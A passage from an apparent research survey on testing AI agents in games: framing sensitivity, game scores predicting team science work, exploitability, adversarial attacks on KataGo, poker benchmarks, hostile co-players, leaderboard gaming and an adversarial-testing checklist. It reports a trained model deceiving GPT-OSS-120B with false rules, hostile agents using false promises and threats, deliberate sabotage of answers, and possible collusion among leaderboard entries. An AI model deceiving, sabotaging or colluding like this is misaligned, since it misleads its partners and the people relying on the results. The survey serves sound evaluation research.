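| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with a plain description of its character and 23% with a more descriptive version of the same character. A tester who tried only one description would have called the model either very cooperative or very uncooperative. Taking the largest of several differences exaggerates the smaller effects, but this doesn't matter for the large effects of the character description. Four of the twelve effects (Gemini 2.5 Flash's framing effect and every model's history effect except GPT-5.2's) were not statistically significant.

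The size of the effect depended on the partner. Against four fixed strategies, including tit for tat and constant defection, the same change in GPT-5.2's description shifted its cooperation by 27 points on average. When two copies played each other, the shift was 75 points, probably because both had the new description and each responded to the other's defections. The shift was also larger between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but smaller for DeepSeek V3.2. Testing a model only against fixed strategies can therefore miss most of the sensitivity to the description that appears when models play each other.

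Errors in the test software can look like changes in behaviour. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their own set of four games. In one, each player receives a secret number, claims to have that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other's claim. Rewording the prompt left Claude Haiku's rate of bluffing near 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to 65–67%. Their first release had reported the opposite pattern because of a bug in the analysis. A limit on the length of replies had also caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. Kimi K2's apparently distinctive style in that release came from those replacements.

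### Recognising the game or the test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a famous game. To prevent this, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the two actions blue and yellow and never mentioned prisoners or the game's name. This is a sensible precaution, but only a comparison with the named version could show whether recognition matters. The framing differences of 3 to 19 points in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* don't show whether it does, because the versions differ in more than the name.

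Recognising a game also differs from suspecting a test. A model could recognise the prisoner's dilemma and still treat the payoffs as real, or it could suspect that an unfamiliar negotiation was a test. Suspecting a test might partly explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated far more in high-stakes stories than in games presented only as payoffs, but so might the stakes or the instructions to maximise points.

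To isolate the effect, a tester could keep the game, payoffs and partners fixed and vary one sentence about how people will use the results. The tester would need to run this against both scripted partners and other models. If behaviour changed a lot only against other models, the models' responses to each other might have amplified a small shift in each one.

### From games to useful work

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), is the most direct study of whether behaviour in games predicts performance on useful work. They measured how 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, played six games from behavioural economics, usually in two groups of five. They then had teams of agents built on the same models analyse data and write a scientific report.

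The four science tasks were modelling animal populations, finding faults in sensor data, discovering medical markers and mapping resources. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on the data, the model, the evaluation and the writing. The teams shared one budget, and if it ran out, the report would be incomplete. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations. GPT-5.4 mini graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the researchers put these grades on scales from 0 to 1.

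#### The size of the association

Each figure below is the expected change in a grade when a model's game score is one standard deviation higher and everything else in the statistical model stays the same.

| Game | What the game score measures | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort, when the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
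| Collective risk | Contributions towards a target that prevents a loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring | Units taken from a shared pool for joint production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool | Units taken from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with punishment | Units taken when group members can fine one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods | Tokens given to the player's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

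All the 95% intervals exclude zero except the one for completeness in the plain common-pool game. The associations with accuracy are small. An increase of 0.019 is less than a tenth of a point on the grader's five-point scale, and the grader's accuracy marks differed from those of human experts by 0.76 points on average.

More cooperative models also did not consistently write better reports. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate but less complete reports.

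The two largest figures are probably not separate effects. A change of 0.651 would cover most of the quality scale. The two common-pool games are nearly the same, so AI models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other. The statistical model can therefore give the two scores large opposite weights that mostly cancel. An AI model that scored one standard deviation higher in both games would have a predicted quality only 0.131 higher. When the researchers estimated the game scores separately from the science results, the two weights shrank to 0.418 and −0.261.

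#### What the O-ring result means

The O-ring game, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, is the only one with a sizeable association in the same direction for both quality and completeness, and its association with accuracy is negative too. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models which take more from the pool do worse work. But taking units is also how a player contributes. If each of the ten players takes w units, each group of five produces

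1000 × (1 − w/20) × (w/10)⁵,

and everyone shares a reward if both groups reach 50. At five units each, production is 23 and the project fails. At six, it is 54 and the project succeeds, leaving each player with 20 − 6 = 14 points. Taking more than six only wastes resources.

A low average can therefore come from agents that avoid waste or from agents that fail to do their part, and a high average can come from agents that are wasteful or determined to succeed. Counting how often a group reached the target and how many units it used beyond the minimum would distinguish these cases.

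Some small models also chose extreme numbers across games. They made nearly maximum effort in the weakest-link game, which looks cooperative, and took nearly the maximum from the common pool, which looks selfish. Judging them by a single game would have been misleading.

#### Controls for general ability

A capable model might do well in both the games and the science tasks, so the researchers controlled for scores on three tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. They also controlled for model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and conditions such as the task and the budget. The table shows the associations that remained after these controls.

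Forty-one models are too few for these controls to settle the question. Each model has only one set of game scores, so it adds only one comparison between game behaviour and work, however many reports its teams write. The analysis includes 11 measures that differ only between models, six from the games and five for ability and type. Its published formula has no term for other lasting differences between models and treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The researchers claim only an association, not a cause.

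An experiment in the study tested this more directly by prompting agents to think about what others know and want. The prompt moved their play in the games towards the best outcome for the group. The same kind of prompt did little to improve their work on the science tasks, where it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

#### Using games as a first screen

The researchers suggest using the games to screen models before running time-consuming team tasks. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. Scores were stable with about 20 rounds, so screening a model takes about as long as three science runs.

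Whether the screen saves money depends on how well it predicts the work of models that weren't used to fit it. A tester could check this by fitting the relationship on some model families, predicting the results for the others, and comparing those predictions with ones from ability tests alone. The study also leaves out the largest closed models. Because every team consisted of a single model, it doesn't show whether the games would help someone choose models for a mixed team.

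The outcome being predicted could also be closer to an agent's intended use. Magentic Marketplace simulates a market of buying and selling agents, Vending-Bench Arena has agents run competing vending businesses, and CooperBench has coding agents work on shared software. Running the same models through one of these and through the behavioural games would test how well the game scores predict behaviour in trade or programming. If the agents will negotiate prices, for example, the tester could check whether a bargaining score predicts their profit in the market better than a general ability score does.

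## Whether scores hold against opponents that seek weaknesses

Most of the opponents described so far try to play the game well or follow a fixed habit. A deployed agent may also meet an opponent that has studied it. That opponent doesn't need to be good at the game if it can find something the agent does badly and make the agent do it every time.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's exploitability is how far its result can fall below what perfect play would guarantee. If v* is the guaranteed result and v(a, b) is agent a's average result against opponent b, then

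exploitability of a = v* − min v(a, b),

where the minimum covers every possible opponent. The opponent that reaches this minimum is the best reply to a.

In rock, paper, scissors, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, v* is 0. An agent that plays rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. An agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, yet it can still top a pool. It wins 78% of its games against seven agents that always play rock and two that always play scissors. The scissors players come last with 17% (counting draws as half a win), but they beat the leader every time. No opponent can exploit a player that chooses the three moves with equal probability, but that player averages only 50% in any pool.

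Finding the exact best reply to an agent means working through the whole game, which is impossible for Go or full-size poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) estimate it in *Approximate Exploitability* by freezing the agent and training an opponent against it. The opponent can then treat the agent as part of the environment and learn to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent's gain is only a lower bound on the possible gain, because a better opponent may exist. In a simplified game of hold'em, the trained opponent achieved only 69% of the possible gain against an agent that always calls, one of the simplest strategies.

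A match against a strong player does not show how much an agent could lose to an opponent that seeks its weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, a nearly perfect player won 0.72 points a game from a weak trained agent, while an opponent trained specifically against that agent won about 2.2.

The effort needed to exploit an agent matters too. A strong chess program that loses to one line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training the opponent needed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a low-compute version of this test for an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Small networks trained against an early saved copy of the agent won about 1 point a round, but later copies were increasingly hard for them to exploit.

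### The KataGo experiments

KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of it. An attacker started from random play, faced early versions of KataGo first, and moved on to stronger versions as its own play improved. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict replies while planning its moves.

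The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took about 0.1% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another.

The second attacker got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the ring. KataGo misjudged these groups so badly that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

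Searching more helped KataGo only partly. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, enough to play well above the best human level, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker that beats KataGo, a Go program, was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. Amateurs can beat the attacker, even though they lose to KataGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's method from its game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

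#### Later defences

KataGo's developer tried to defend against the attack by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

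| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

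The rows come from different attackers, and some attacks won less often with more search. The one that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Most of the attacks still used rings of stones, in shapes that look only slightly different to a human. The attack that won 91% of games was new and relied on KataGo needlessly giving away two stones.

The defences made attacks harder, and each stopped the original attacker almost completely. Replaying only the 2022 attack would therefore have revealed little wrong with any of the defended programs, so testing a defence requires training a new attacker against it.

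### Language models against strong programs

GPT-5.2, the winner of Game Arena's ten-model poker tournament, was the only model with a winning record against every opponent. It voluntarily put money into the pot on 96% of its hands, more than any other model. Good players also enter most hands in two-player poker, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But playing weak hands is most profitable against opponents who fold too often or bet badly later in the hand, and the tournament had several. GPT-5 mini's losses alone added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each of the other nine models' overall results.

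An average over such a pool measures how well a model wins chips from other language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) instead had 14 models, three of which had also played in the Game Arena tournament, play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program well above human level. They did not test GPT-5.2, but its successor, GPT-5.3, did best and still lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 per 100.

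| Model | Against nine language models (big blinds per 100 hands) | Against GTO Wizard AI (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27 | −60 ± 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | −22 ± 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −30 ± 8 |

Against the expert program, Grok 4 did about as badly as an agent that always folds (−65). Its frequent reraising may be the reason. When an opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, Grok 4 reraised 57% of the time, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Frequent reraising wins chips from players who fold too much but loses them to one who doesn't. The comparison is rough because the stacks were twice as deep in the expert test, models saw no history of earlier hands, and the gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is only 1.8 times its combined uncertainty.

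Even this test doesn't measure exploitability, because GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed strategy close to a Nash equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent. An agent loses to it by making moves that are bad against a perfect player, but not by being predictable. Similarly, an agent that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against random play. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best starting hands, so an opponent who noticed could fold to its reraises. The loss of 16 is therefore a lower bound on what GPT-5.3 would lose to an opponent that played the best reply to its strategy.

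In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played the models against the engine Stockfish at several strength settings to place their ratings on a familiar scale. This also measures general strength, because Stockfish searches for good moves, not for a particular model's weaknesses. In Connect Four, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that none of the frontier models tested won any of its ten games against a tree-search program. The models lasted 10.3 moves on average, whereas with perfect play each side makes at least 20. A model that wins none of ten games could still have a true win rate as high as 28%.

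Opponents from outside a pool of agents can also reverse the pool's ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training agents for a card game. In one method, agents practised more against fixed opponents and less against copies of themselves. A random player, a hand-written bot and two language models all did worst against these agents, yet the same agents finished near the bottom of a playoff among the trained agents.

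Some language models resist simple attempts to exploit them. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round games of rock, paper, scissors against bots, some of which looked for patterns in their opponent's moves. Against these adaptive bots, people and GPT-OSS-120B won less often than random play would, but Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 did not. The bots track only short sequences of moves, so a trained attacker might still find a pattern they missed.

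### Hostile co-players

In a mixed-motive game, the opponent's best reply may not hurt the agent. For example, the best reply to tit for tat in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate. A tester therefore needs to report both how much the opponent gains and how much the agent loses.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* includes a best-reply test of this kind. Two players repeatedly divide some coins. In each round, private rock, paper or scissors hands determine which player values a coin at 10 points and which at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maximise its own points against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B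 accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both targets were set to low reasoning effort, which may have made them easier to fool.

The study also trained three kinds of agent for this game and paired them with one another.

| Agent | Points per round with its own kind | Points per round with a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Reciprocating | 41.6 | 26.2 |
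| Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The cooperative agents lost about two thirds of their score when they met a selfish partner. Defectors had similarly exploited Melting Pot's reward-sharing agents. The reciprocating agents scored somewhat lower with each other than the cooperative agents did, but they lost far less to selfish partners. A new opponent trained against a reciprocating agent learned to cooperate.

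One hostile agent can also ruin a group. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, placed one uncooperative agent among four in GovSim, the shared-resource simulation. The uncooperative agent followed one of six plans, including greed, false promises, threats and panic buying. The table shows averages across all six plans.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative (of 12) | Rounds survived, one hostile | Average gain, all cooperative | Average gain, one hostile |
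|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 6.0 | 120 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 5.2 | 120 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 58 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

Mistral 7B's score did not drop, but only because its groups were already destroying the resource in the first round. A small drop is evidence of robustness only if the original score was good.

How far scores drop also depends on the quality of the attack. With GPT-4.1 mini, a hostile agent following an unchecked plan cut a combined measure of the group's health to 51% of its normal level. When a language model first scored several plans and rejected unsuitable ones, the figure fell to 23%. A tester who tried only the unchecked plan would have underestimated the damage.

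Sabotage has also lowered scores on ordinary questions. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), one of three agents answering a knowledge test together gave wrong answers on purpose. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points under two common ways of organising the team, but by 2.9 points under a method that learns which agents should communicate. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 70 questions. If so, the difference between those drops would be five questions.

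### Gaming the leaderboard

These attacks all change what happens in a game, but a developer can also improve its leaderboard position by influencing which results count, without changing how its agent plays. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, but much of their evidence comes from public records.

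"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest score inflates a model's rating even if all the versions are equally good. The same model, entered twice under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

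Selective disclosure would work just as well with game results, because any finite set of games involves luck. If ten identical agents are rated with a standard error of s, the highest rating will be about 1.54s too high on average. For Gemini 3.8 Flash in Game Arena's November chess ratings, s is about 19 points, so picking the best of ten would add about 29 points, more than the 22 points between second and third place. Nothing suggests that a developer has done this in Game Arena, but its ratings could be inflated this way if private entries were possible.

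The other faults carry over to different degrees.

| Fault in Chatbot Arena | Does it apply to games? |
|---|---|
| Some developers' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, others' in about 3% | Partly. A scheduler may have good reason to favour close pairs, but the mix of opponents still affects ratings |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data | Less. Anyone with the rules and the harness can generate practice games |
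| 205 of 243 models had stopped appearing, but only 47 were on the official list of retired models | Yes. Removing models can break the chains of opponents that link the others' ratings |
| Voters may prefer a style of answer | No, if the rules decide the winner. Yes, if a language model awards the points |

Singh and colleagues found that training on Chatbot Arena data raised a model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit elsewhere. In games, practice is a bigger concern than unequal access to data, because a developer can practise a published game without limit. Games also allow collusion, since a developer with several entries could have some of them lose to another on purpose. The winner of the Melting Pot contest showed that agents can recognise each other from a few moves.

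Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three. Another remedy is to rate the chosen version only on games played after it was chosen. MindGames did this by freezing the entries and resetting the ratings.

### A minimum adversarial check

A tester without the budget to train an attacker can still search for one.

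1. **Freeze the agent.** Fix the model, the prompt and the harness, and decide in advance how much to spend.
2. **Prepare about 20 attackers.** Some can be simple scripts, such as constant defection or a program that predicts the agent's next move from its past ones. A language model can write others after reading records of the agent's games. If the game allows messages, include attackers that lie about the rules and break promises.
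3. **Play 20 games against each.** Keep the attacker that does the most damage.
4. **Play 200 new games against that attacker**, swapping seats.
5. **Report the whole search.** Give the agent's score beside its usual one, the attacker's gain, the number of attackers tried and the cost.

The fourth step needs new games because the highest of several measured win rates tends to be an overestimate, as on a leaderboard. Over 20 games, a win rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the top scorer among 20 equally good attackers would look about 21 points better than it is.

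The check takes 600 games. If the attackers are scripts, only one side runs a paid model, so at Game Arena's average prices the check would cost about $170 in Bargaining, $2,500 in chess and $10,400 in poker. For poker, a match against an expert program is a cheaper start. Provost and colleagues played 5,000 hands per model, which cost between $3 and $1,915 depending on the model. Training an attacker can cost far more. Training the two KataGo attackers took 20 and 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or roughly $1,000 and $107,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

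Finding an opponent that beats the agent is strong evidence of a weakness, because others can use the same opponent to confirm it. Forming a judgment that the agent is robust is harder when the search finds no such opponent. If an attacker wins none of its 200 games, its true win rate is probably below 1.5%, but an attacker nobody tried could still do better. People had used and studied KataGo for about three years before anyone reported the ring attack. The tester has to search again after any change to the agent, including a fix for a known weakness.

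In a mixed-motive game, an agent can also pass a test against opponents that seek weaknesses by never cooperating. No opponent can push an agent that always defects below the payoff for mutual defection, so the test result is useful only alongside the agent's score with cooperative partners.
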